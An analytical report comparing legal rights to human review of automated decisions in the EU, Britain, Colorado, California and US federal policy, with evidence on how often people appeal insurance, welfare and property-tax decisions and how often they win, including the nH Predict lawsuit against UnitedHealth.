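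EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put this directive into national law. Workers enforce it mainly through that law, in courts and before regulators, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for the full set of rights.

### Britain allows more automation

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its version of Article 22 for decisions made since February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organization can now automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make their case, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records.

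The Act's definition of "solely" partly closes the gap. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. An employee merely clicking "confirm" should not count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so they could widen the gap again without a new Act. The data protection regulator, the ICO, opened a consultation on its guidance in March 2026.

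The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an officer could have intervened but never opened the file.

Under the Act's ordinary safeguards, as under the GDPR's, the organization reviews its own decision, and neither law specifies when it must change the result. If the organization ignores a request, the person can complain to it under a statutory procedure and then go to the regulator or a court. The procedure applies from June 19, 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

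### Colorado asks whether AI affected the outcome

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people depend on state laws and on the rules of particular programs. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as a framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

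The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies if software "materially influences" the decision, meaning the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or recommending a result. Whether a human signs off on the decision doesn't affect this test. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review.

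Under the law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must not simply default to the software's output. This would help the warehouse worker from the disability example, because a reviewer could not rely on the AI summary that left out her specialist's report. The law excludes some tools that only summarize information for a human, but the tool in her case would fit the law's definition because it also recommended refusal. If it had only written the summary, she might have had no rights under the law. The duties also cover only users that count as a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether a state agency does.

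The law has other large exclusions. Insurers that comply with Colorado's separate rules on algorithms in insurance are exempt. Health care providers and health plans covered by federal privacy law are also mostly exempt, except as employers. The law excludes fraud-prevention technologies too, so it might not cover a Colorado system like MiDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people in Michigan of fraud.

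Even where the law applies, a company owes human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill doesn't define this phrase, and a company could argue that careful review of a low-value decision costs too much. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review process by January 1, 2027, and may use them to limit when companies can make this argument. The National Law Review warned that the final rules might arrive close to the start date.

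If a company ignores a person's request, that person cannot sue under this law, though existing claims, such as those for discrimination, remain available. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and usually has to give the company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers most of the important decisions companies make about people.

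### California and the federal government

California's privacy rules, approved in September 2025, are narrower. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, the rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, says a business can avoid them by having enough human involvement. The employee must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is a demanding form of human sign-off, but a business that meets it does not have to provide any of the rights below.

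Before the decision, the business must announce its use of the technology, and the person can generally opt out. The business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The company therefore chooses whether to offer people an opt-out or an appeal. A separate exception covers some hiring and admission decisions. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. The privacy agency and the attorney general enforce the rules, and people cannot sue over a refused appeal.

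California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed in the fall of 2026, will give workers further protection (Maxwell, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). Employers may not discipline or fire someone based on an automated system alone. If the system was the main evaluator, a human must review and corroborate the decision, and the worker can ask to see the data behind it (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, 2026). These duties start on July 1, 2027 (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026).

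An April 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, sets the policy for federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services, with or without human oversight. AI used in decisions about benefits is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the memorandum's minimum requirements in place. One requirement is to give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate", and agencies can use an existing appeals process. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement if it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations.

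If a use of AI doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop it. That is a stronger consequence than most of these laws provide. But the agency owes this duty to OMB, so a claimant whose agency ignores the memorandum still has to rely on the benefit program's own appeal.

The table compares the main rules. The dates are when each one starts to apply.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Part AI must play | Who reviews | What the review can change | If ignored |
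|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (May 2018) | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Sole basis, including a score that another company draws on strongly | A human at the organization | Not specified | Regulator or court |
| AI Act Article 86 (August 2026, with doubts about existing systems) | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Output is a basis for the decision | Nobody | Nothing; explanation only | Complaint to regulator |
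| Digital Services Act (February 2024) | Limits on posts, accounts and earnings | None | Platform, then an outside body | The whole decision, but the outside result does not bind | Regulator or court |
| Platform Work Directive (national laws due December 2026) | Significant decisions about app workers | Takes or supports the decision | Platform | The decision, with compensation if it cannot be corrected | Regulator or court |
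| UK Act (February 2026) | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | No meaningful human involvement | A human at the organization | Not specified | Regulator or court |
| Colorado (January 2027) | Jobs, housing, lending and other listed areas | Materially influences the outcome | A trained human with authority | Wrong data and the decision | Attorney general only |
| California privacy rules (January 2027) | Jobs, housing, lending, education and health care | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | A human, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | The whole decision | State agency or attorney general |
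| OMB memorandum (April 2026) | Federal decisions about rights, safety or services | A principal basis | The agency | Depends on the program's appeal | Agency must stop using the AI |

### The same error with and without a real review

Suppose a landlord's software recommends refusing a woman's rental application because it has misidentified her as someone who was once evicted, and an employee confirms the recommendation after ten seconds. She would probably have a right to contest the refusal in the EU and Britain, because the employee's part was only a formality. California's rules would cover the decision for the same reason, if the landlord's business is large enough to come under the state's privacy law. Colorado's rules would cover it because the recommendation affected the outcome.

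Now suppose the employee spends twenty minutes on the application. He reads her references, checks her income, and has full authority to accept her, but he believes the eviction record and rejects her. His review looks like a human decision under Article 22, meaningful involvement under the British Act, and enough involvement to avoid California's rules. She might be able to use the SCHUFA ruling against another company if that company had produced the recommendation as a score and she could show that the landlord drew strongly on that score. In Colorado, her rights would be the same as before.

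She lost the apartment because of the same mistake in both versions, but in three of the four places her right to contest depends on how long and how carefully an employee looked at her file, which she can't observe. American federal law gives her one way around this problem. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can dispute an error in a tenant screening company's report, whoever made the final decision. The company must then investigate, but the landlord doesn't have to offer her the apartment.

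One argument for treating the two versions differently is that a law that excuses companies from hearing appeals when they put a capable person in charge of the first decision gives them a reason to do so, and that person may prevent errors that would otherwise need an appeal. The strength of this argument depends on how often people notice when a machine's recommendations are wrong. The employee in the second version worked carefully and still missed the error. He had no duty to ask the applicant, who knew at once that she had never been evicted.

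## Who appeals, and who lets a wrong decision stand?

After spotting the false eviction record, the rental applicant would still have to decide whether to dispute it. Researchers who counted appeals in health insurance and welfare found that most refusals go unchallenged. Their counts either mix human and automated decisions or come from programs where caseworkers decided, so they mainly show how people respond to refusals in general.

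### How often do people appeal?

Medicare Advantage has some of the clearest figures because plans must report their refusals and appeals. Patients and providers appealed 7.5% of refused prior authorization requests in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, according to KFF. At the 2024 rate, they appealed about 470,000 of that year's refusals and left 3.6 million unchallenged. The share appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may be less inclined to fight its refusals, but the data don't show the reason.

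The rate also varies with the type of care. It was 18% for refused nursing facility stays, compared with 31% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to inspector general figures reported by KFF. One possible reason is the price of the care. In 2023, traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay, $24,000 for rehabilitation and $43,000 for long-term hospital care.

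The chance of winning doesn't explain this pattern, because plans reversed far more of the nursing facility refusals than of the others. In traditional Medicare, too, people appealed 1.5% of medical equipment refusals in 2022 and 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance trips, although the equipment appeals succeeded more than twice as often. The few people who appealed equipment refusals may have had the clearest cases, so the refusals that went unappealed were not necessarily wrong as often.

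Appeals are much rarer in the plans that individuals buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts at least 262,982 appeals against about 85 million denied in-network claims, or 0.3%. But these claims were for care patients had already received, and many of the denials gave patients little to dispute. A quarter of the recorded reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. If a doctor's office files a new claim and the insurer pays it, the old claim still counts as denied.

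Surveys produce very different estimates. In the 2025 survey used in the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, about one in five of the 4,589 privately insured adults said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of this group said they had challenged the refusal.

Both figures could be right. A patient's hospital visit might produce ten denied claims, nine of them duplicates that she never hears about. She phones the insurer to argue about the tenth. She would count as one person who challenged a refusal in a survey, but as ten denials in the insurer's data, with perhaps no appeals if the insurer doesn't treat a phone call as a formal appeal. People are also more likely to remember a refusal that they fought.

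| Decisions | Period | Denominator | Share appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization | 2024 | 4.1 million refused requests | 11.5% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility stays | June 2024 | Refused requests at 19 companies | 18% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization | Fiscal 2022 | 72,029 refused requests | 6.4% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 2024 | About 85 million denied in-network claims | 0.3% |
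| Private insurance, survey | 2025 | Adults who reported a refusal in their family | About half |

Appeal rates need more care in systems with several levels of appeal, such as British benefits. Suppose the department refuses 1,000 claims, 300 claimants ask for reconsideration, the department upholds 200 of those refusals, and 50 claimants go on to the tribunal. The tribunal appeal rate is 5% of all refusals but 25% of the 200 refusals that claimants could take to the tribunal.

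Appeal rates for US disability benefits are also hard to measure because a claim and its appeals can last several years. If an agency refuses 100,000 people one year and 60,000 the next, and 30% of them appeal a year after the refusal, it receives 30,000 appeals in the second year. Dividing those by that year's 60,000 refusals gives an appeal rate of 50%, when the true rate is 30%. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) avoids this error by following each year's applicants through every level. It warns that its count of appeals by people who applied in 2025 may be too low, because many of them still had time to appeal.

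Some institutions don't publish the numbers needed to calculate an appeal rate. A federal rule now requires many health insurers to post yearly figures on prior authorization, including the percentage of refusals they reverse on appeal. But they don't have to report the number of appeals, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). An insurer that reports a 0% reversal rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

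### Income, race and education

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Michal Horný, Olivia Yu and Alex Hoagland examined 51,299 denied claims for care that privately insured American adults received between 2017 and 2019. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports that low-income patients and their providers were less likely to challenge a denial than those with household incomes above $50,000. Insurers reversed 48% of contested denials for families earning under $50,000, slightly less than the 52% for those earning over $100,000, according to Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed*.

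Patients from historically marginalized groups were generally less likely than white patients to contest a denial but more likely to win if they did. Black and Hispanic patients still saved less on average. These results by race are harder to interpret, but the researchers suggest that some minority patients may have contested only unmistakably wrong denials, and that they may have faced discrimination or had access only to providers with few resources.

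Education had no association with contesting or winning. That is surprising if the main obstacle is understanding the rules, but the data do not show whether the patient or the provider started each challenge. Horný and Hoagland (2026), in *Health Insurance Claim Denials*, explain that providers have a strong incentive to pursue insurers for payment, because collecting from patients is less reliable. But many lack the staff to do it, and they cite an estimate that more than two-thirds of denied claims are never resubmitted. A patient's income may therefore matter partly because richer patients go to clinics with better billing offices.

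Low-income patients also start with more denials. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) found in *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive care claims for households with incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% for those with $100,000 or more. That is 2,110 and 1,020 denials per 100,000 claims. Suppose the poorer group contests 40% of its denials and the richer group 50%, and that they win at the 48% and 52% rates above. About 1,705 denials would then stand in the poorer group and 755 in the richer one. The ratio between the groups would rise from about 2.1 to 2.3, so most of the inequality in this example comes from the original denials, and helping poorer patients appeal would reduce it only a little.

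Miranda Yaver's *Rationing by Inconvenience* reports a similar pattern for income. Yaver (2024) surveyed 1,340 American adults about insurance refusals and interviewed 110 patients, physicians and former insurance executives. Less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal. Among those who appealed, people in worse health and Black patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, were significantly less likely to win. The finding about Black patients differs from the *Health Affairs* result, but that study covered private insurance and included challenges by providers.

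### Why people leave an error alone

In the early 1980s, William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described the path to a dispute as "naming, blaming, claiming". A person recognizes a harm, holds someone responsible for it, and asks them for a remedy. People can drop out at any step, and appeal statistics record only those who reach the last one.

The warehouse worker whose AI summary left out a specialist's report might never get past the naming stage. If her refusal letter says only that she can do a desk job, she may conclude that the rules are strict and not suspect that the agency overlooked the report. Errors in medical bills can be similarly hard to spot, and *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* (Duffy, Frasco and Trish, 2024) notes that patients have to identify billing mistakes themselves.

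It is hard to tell who is to blame for a decision when several organizations took part in it. In the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, some patients weren't sure whether to contact their doctor or their insurer about a refusal, and each could send them to the other. One woman who challenged a refused claim for an ultrasound said staff transferred her back and forth and took days to return her calls.

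A person who knows whom to challenge still faces the administrative burdens of dealing with an institution. The learning burden is finding out what the rules are and how to appeal. The paperwork burden includes forms, evidence and time on the phone. The psychological burden includes stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's own affairs.

Some people don't appeal because they don't know whether they can or how to start. Among people who didn't appeal a refused prior authorization, 34% were unsure they had the right and 32% didn't know whom to contact, according to AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that over half of low-income adults who left a disputed bill unchallenged gave one of these reasons. Even fewer people know about independent review.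 In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace insurance believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert.

The most common reason for not appealing in AJMC's figures, given by 43%, was doubt that an appeal would make any difference. Yaver found that people who underestimated how often patients win appeals were less likely to appeal their own refusals. Pessimism may stop people from appealing, or people who appealed and won may have come to believe that winning is common. A single survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

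Giving up can make financial sense even for someone who is right. Successful challenges in the *Health Affairs* study saved patients an average of $136 per claim, according to Health Exec. With a 50% chance of success, challenging such a claim is worth $68, but if it takes four hours and the patient values her time at $20 an hour, it costs her $80. If she believes her chance is only 10%, the challenge seems worth less than $14, which doesn't justify even one hour. A $3,000 ambulance bill, like one that a focus group participant received, would justify far more effort. Small errors are therefore likely to go uncorrected, even if an institution makes the same one thousands of times.

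An institution may profit when people let wrong decisions stand. If a plan wrongly refuses 100 nursing facility stays worth $16,000 each and 18 patients win on appeal, the plan saves $1.3 million on the other 82, minus the cost of any care they get instead. The published figures don't show that plans refuse care for this reason. But Horný and Hoagland argue that automation has made it much cheaper for insurers to issue denials that they later reverse, which may encourage more denials of doubtful claims.

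### What welfare recipients told Vicki Lens

Surveys list reasons but reveal little about how people weigh them. For *Seeking Justice*, Lens (2009) interviewed 59 people in New York City and suburban Suffolk County who had received notices reducing or stopping their welfare payments. Officials, not AI, made these decisions, and most were penalties for missing a work-related appointment. Fourteen interviewees, all in Suffolk, had not appealed.

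Most of the fourteen knew about their rights, and many knew the agency had made a mistake. They mainly thought an appeal was pointless, because they saw the hearing as part of the same agency that had ignored them. One said, "you're not going to win against social services". Some feared that an annoyed caseworker would cut off their benefits. Others were too tired of the agency's procedures to start another one. Almost none had discussed the decision with anyone, and one woman explained that she didn't like to tell people she was on welfare.

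The people who appealed had an equally low opinion of the agency. But they saw their caseworkers as opponents and felt they had little to lose by challenging them, and some took pride in standing up for themselves. They also talked to friends, social workers, community groups and other recipients, who encouraged them and explained what to do. In several cases the caseworker suggested the appeal.

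This contrast comes from a small sample that Lens did not choose at random. She found most of the New York City participants through advocacy organizations, so we would expect them to have people supporting them. The appeal rates she cites from her earlier work provide some independent evidence for the contrast. They were as high as 21% in New York City but only 3.5% in the rest of the state. A legal right to a hearing can't explain that difference, because the whole state has the same welfare laws and hearing system. The rates in Texas and Wisconsin were below 1%.

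Part of the explanation may be that appeals encourage more appeals. One Suffolk woman who hadn't appealed said she had never heard of anyone using a hearing, which would be less likely in a place where one refusal in five leads to a hearing. Lens (2011), in *Contesting the Bureaucracy*, drew on interviews with 79 people and observations of 215 hearings. She found that people learned about the law and the agency's practices at hearings and used this knowledge when they dealt with the agency later. Someone who receives a wrong decision on a first claim has none of this experience.

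### Cook County's property values

If people with more money appeal more, appeals could reverse the benefits of a fairer algorithm. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, gives some evidence on this. The county assessor values each home for property tax, and the owner can appeal the valuation. The assessor's office used to combine simple statistical models with undocumented manual changes, and it valued cheaper homes at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones. In 2021 it began using a machine-learning model to value homes in Chicago.

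In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) compared Chicago with parts of the county that had not yet switched to the model. In 2020 the "price slope" in Chicago was about −0.43, meaning that a home worth 10% more had an assessed value about 4% lower relative to its price. A slope of zero would treat cheap and expensive homes alike. The reform raised the slope by 0.216, removing about half the unfairness. This lowered the assessed value of a $200,000 home by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home, which could cut the cheaper home's tax bill by about $660 a year.

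Owners of expensive homes have more to gain from an appeal. At Chicago's estimated tax rate of 1.69%, a 10% cut in value saves the owner of the $200,000 home $338 a year and the owner of the $543,000 home $918. If owners of expensive homes appealed more often or won larger cuts, the final values could be less fair than the model's. But Liu repeated the analysis using values after appeals and found that the reform had nearly the same effect.

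This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the appeals were fair, because Liu measured how much the reform changed the slope. If appeals by richer owners made the slope worse by 0.05 both before and after the reform, it would go from −0.48 to about −0.26 instead of from −0.43 to −0.21, and the improvement would be the same. So appeals did not cancel the reform's benefit, but they could still have favored expensive homes as much as they did under the old system.

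The model also left many individual errors to correct. Its values in Chicago differed from sale prices by an average of 28%, down from 40% under the old system. Where a local government needs to raise a fixed amount of tax, neighbors cover what the owners of undervalued homes don't pay, and every successful appeal shifts a little more of the bill to people who didn't appeal.

### Do people contest AI decisions more or less than human ones?

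None of the appeal rates above answers this question, because none compares similar decisions made with and without AI. The HHS OIG data on nursing facilities come fairly close. In those data, naviHealth, the contractor that reportedly uses AI, refused 14% of requests, while plans that handled requests themselves refused 11%. The OIG summary gives no separate appeal rate for naviHealth. Even if it did, a difference in appeals might not be due to AI, because naviHealth may also differ from the plans in its staff, training and mix of patients.

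Lens's interviews suggest that AI could either encourage or discourage appeals. Many of the people who appealed thought their caseworker would never know or care, and Lens concludes that an impersonal bureaucracy can make formal complaints easier. Automation might reduce the fear of retaliation, since software can't resent an appeal. But recipients found it hard to work out who had made a decision and whom to persuade, and those who didn't appeal thought the system would never change. A refusal that seems to come from a computer could make both problems worse. Neither effect is likely if people don't know that AI was involved.

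Researchers could test this in Cook County by comparing appeal rates in areas that had switched to the new model with those in areas that had not. The model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. For health insurance, Horný and Hoagland suggest linking records of denied claims to information about which insurers use AI. Either study would have to account for changes in accuracy. If Chicago homeowners appealed less after 2021, they might have found it harder to argue with an algorithm, or had fewer bad valuations to appeal.

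## How often do appeals succeed?

People who appeal often win, but their chances depend on the kind of decision. In June 2024, private Medicare plans reversed 95% of the nursing facility refusals that patients and providers appealed, but only 36% of the appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes all or part of the original decision. American health insurers now publish enough figures to suggest some reasons for such gaps, but none of the figures separate refusals that AI influenced from the rest.

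### Why 80.7% and 67% are not a trend

KFF reports that in 2024, Medicare Advantage plans wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the prior authorization refusals that people appealed. The rate had been above 80% every year since 2019. People appealed only 11.5% of the year's 4.1 million refusals, so the plans reversed about 380,000 of them.

KFF collected the 2025 figures that insurers must now post on their websites. The reversal rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (in which states pay private plans to provide Medicaid coverage), and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans.

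The 2024 and 2025 figures aren't directly comparable, so the drop may not mean that Medicare Advantage plans became much less willing to reverse their decisions. The 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and includes urgent requests. The 2025 figure covers six large insurers with 69% of the members and leaves out appeals of urgent requests, which insurers don't have to report. The government also wants the 2025 figures to combine all levels of appeal, including outside review, but it seems to have made this clear only in early 2026, so some insurers may have counted differently.

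Another difference is that the 2024 rate pools all the appeals, while KFF weighted the 2025 rates by membership. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. The first reverses 9,000 of 10,000 appealed refusals, and the second reverses 400 of 1,000. The pooled rate is 85%, because most of the appeals went to the first insurer. Weighting the same results by membership gives 65%.

Kaiser resembles the second insurer. In 2024 it had the fewest requests per member and the smallest share of refusals appealed, so it had little effect on the pooled rate. It reversed 51% of the appealed refusals, the lowest rate among the large insurers. In 2025 it reversed 40%, and this low rate was weighted by its membership. Centene reversed more than 90% in both years.

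Insurers differ just as much in the other two markets. In Medicaid, UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals, while the other large insurers reversed between 22% and 48%. On HealthCare.gov, reversal rates ranged from 16% at Health Care Service Corporation to 54% at Centene.

Traditional Medicare had a much lower rate, reversing 1,323 refusals in fiscal 2022, or 28.7% of first-level appeals, according to KFF. The rate was 64% for medical equipment, 26% for non-emergency ambulance trips and 22% for certain hospital outpatient services. Those outpatient services include eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, which are often cosmetic and which Medicare may not cover, so it isn't surprising that many of the refusals were upheld. In January 2026, the government began testing AI tools for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states. These figures would make a poor baseline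 for that test because it covers different services.

AI's role in the private plans' refusals is harder to establish. KFF thinks the typical response time of about one day partly reflects the growing use of technology such as AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or refuse with such technology.

### Nursing facilities, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals

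The inspector general's nursing facility report was one of two in June 2026 on care after a hospital stay. According to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians who work in this kind of care, the two reports cover 19 companies with 29.3 million members, or about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment.

HHS OIG found a 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities. It also found that plans reversed 97% of the appealed refusals issued for them by naviHealth, UnitedHealth's subsidiary. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth itself reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility refusals. OIG concluded that plans had initially refused some patients medically necessary care, and raised concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed.

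The second report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found much lower reversal rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals. The rehabilitation hospital rate ranged from 14% at one company to 86% at another. Some of that range could be due to chance if a company decided only a few appeals that month.

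The table compares these rates with the others. The last column shows the share of refusals that people appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeeded.

| Refused requests | Period | Stage | Refusals appealed | Appeals reversed | All refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | Plan's own review | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, large insurers, standard requests | 2025 | All levels, in principle | Not reported | 67% | Unknown |
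| Medicaid managed care, large insurers, standard requests | 2025 | All levels, in principle | Not reported | 47% | Unknown |
| HealthCare.gov plans, large insurers, standard requests | 2025 | All levels, in principle | Not reported | 43% | Unknown |
| Traditional Medicare | Fiscal 2022 | First level | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |
| Nursing facilities | June 2024 | Plan's own review | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | June 2024 | Plan's own review | 31% | 43% | 13% |
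| Long-term care hospitals | June 2024 | Plan's own review | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The three kinds of care have more similar figures in the last column because hospital patients appealed more often but won less often than nursing facility patients. Appeals overturned 17% of all nursing facility refusals and 13% of all refusals for each kind of hospital.

Plans refused a much smaller share of requests for nursing facilities than for the two types of hospital. KFF puts the initial refusal rates at 12% for nursing facilities, 54% for rehabilitation hospitals and 65% for long-term care hospitals. After appeals, about 10%, 47% and 57% of requests were still refused. A regulator who looked only for high reversal rates would investigate the nursing facility refusals and might overlook the care that patients were least likely to get.

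The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor involved. CMS neither accepted nor rejected this. The recommendation remains open, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

NaviHealth is also a defendant in the best-known lawsuit about AI and refused care. Patients and their families sued it and UnitedHealth in November 2023 over a program called nH Predict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarizes their allegations. The plaintiffs say the program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital by comparing them with similar patients. They allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow them. They also allege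 that UnitedHealth knew the program was inaccurate, because appeals reversed over 90% of refused claims and over 80% of refused prior authorizations.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. According to the opinion, UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. The company told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make the decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the program and the reversal rates, and adds that some of the reversal figures appear to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

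The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, when he was 91. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a commentary critical of the company, Wendell Potter (2026) writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group accepts that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf and that it did not cover his care after the refusal, but denies wrongdoing.

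Patients normally have to complete every level of a Medicare appeal before they can sue, and none of these plaintiffs had. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the case go ahead. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new refusal whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the end of the process so that no patient could finish it. At that stage the judge had to treat these allegations as true, and if they were, further appeals would have been futile.

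If the first of these allegations is true, a high reversal rate does not show that patients kept their care. A patient who wins three appeals and gives up after a fourth refusal adds three reversals to the statistics and has a reversal rate of 100%, but still loses the care.

The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern the insurance contract, which said that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that the company broke its promises about how it would make those decisions, so a verdict in their favor might not establish how often nH Predict was wrong.

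Little of the evidence from the case is public. In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it adopted naviHealth and nH Predict, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The timing is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the increase doesn't isolate the effect of the program, because a new contractor can also bring new staff and procedures.

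The court has not yet certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients. Under the timetable in Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, they have until December 31, 2026, to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because at a hearing on September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and told both sides to propose other extensions. The court also let UnitedHealth add a defense, which UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies as the filed rate doctrine. This doctrine generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved.

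### Is 97% an error rate for the algorithm?

The inspector general's 97% for naviHealth can't be used as an error rate for nH Predict, so it doesn't confirm the plaintiffs' 90%. The inspector general did not attribute the refusals to the program. The refusals also concerned admission to a nursing facility, while the plaintiffs say the program estimates how much care a patient needs. The program might have influenced admissions too, but the 97% isn't evidence that it did.

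The "90% error rate" that circulates online has a similar problem. Potter traces it to the complaint, which bases it on the roughly 0.2% of patients who appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. The 0.2% is far below the 18% the inspector general found for nursing facilities, so the two sources probably count different refusals.

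UnitedHealth could settle some of this by checking a sample of its own refusals. In November 2026 it published an audit of how its insurance business writes the clinical criteria for coverage, which found few faults. But the audit did not examine how staff apply those criteria to patients, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, so it does not show whether the insurer refuses people who meet them.

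### Why do the rates differ so much?

The most innocent explanation for a high reversal rate is that appeals include new evidence. Suppose a plan refuses 100 nursing facility requests because they lack the therapist's notes, and hospitals appeal 95 of the refusals and include the notes. The plan could reverse 95% of its refusals even if its first reviewer read every file correctly. Testing this explanation would require comparing the file at the first decision with the file on appeal, and the published rates don't include that comparison.

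A hearing can also change the result, but people often submit new evidence at the same time. We therefore can't tell from the 58.6% reversal rate in *Mathews v. Eldridge* whether the claimants' own accounts or their new medical records persuaded the judges.

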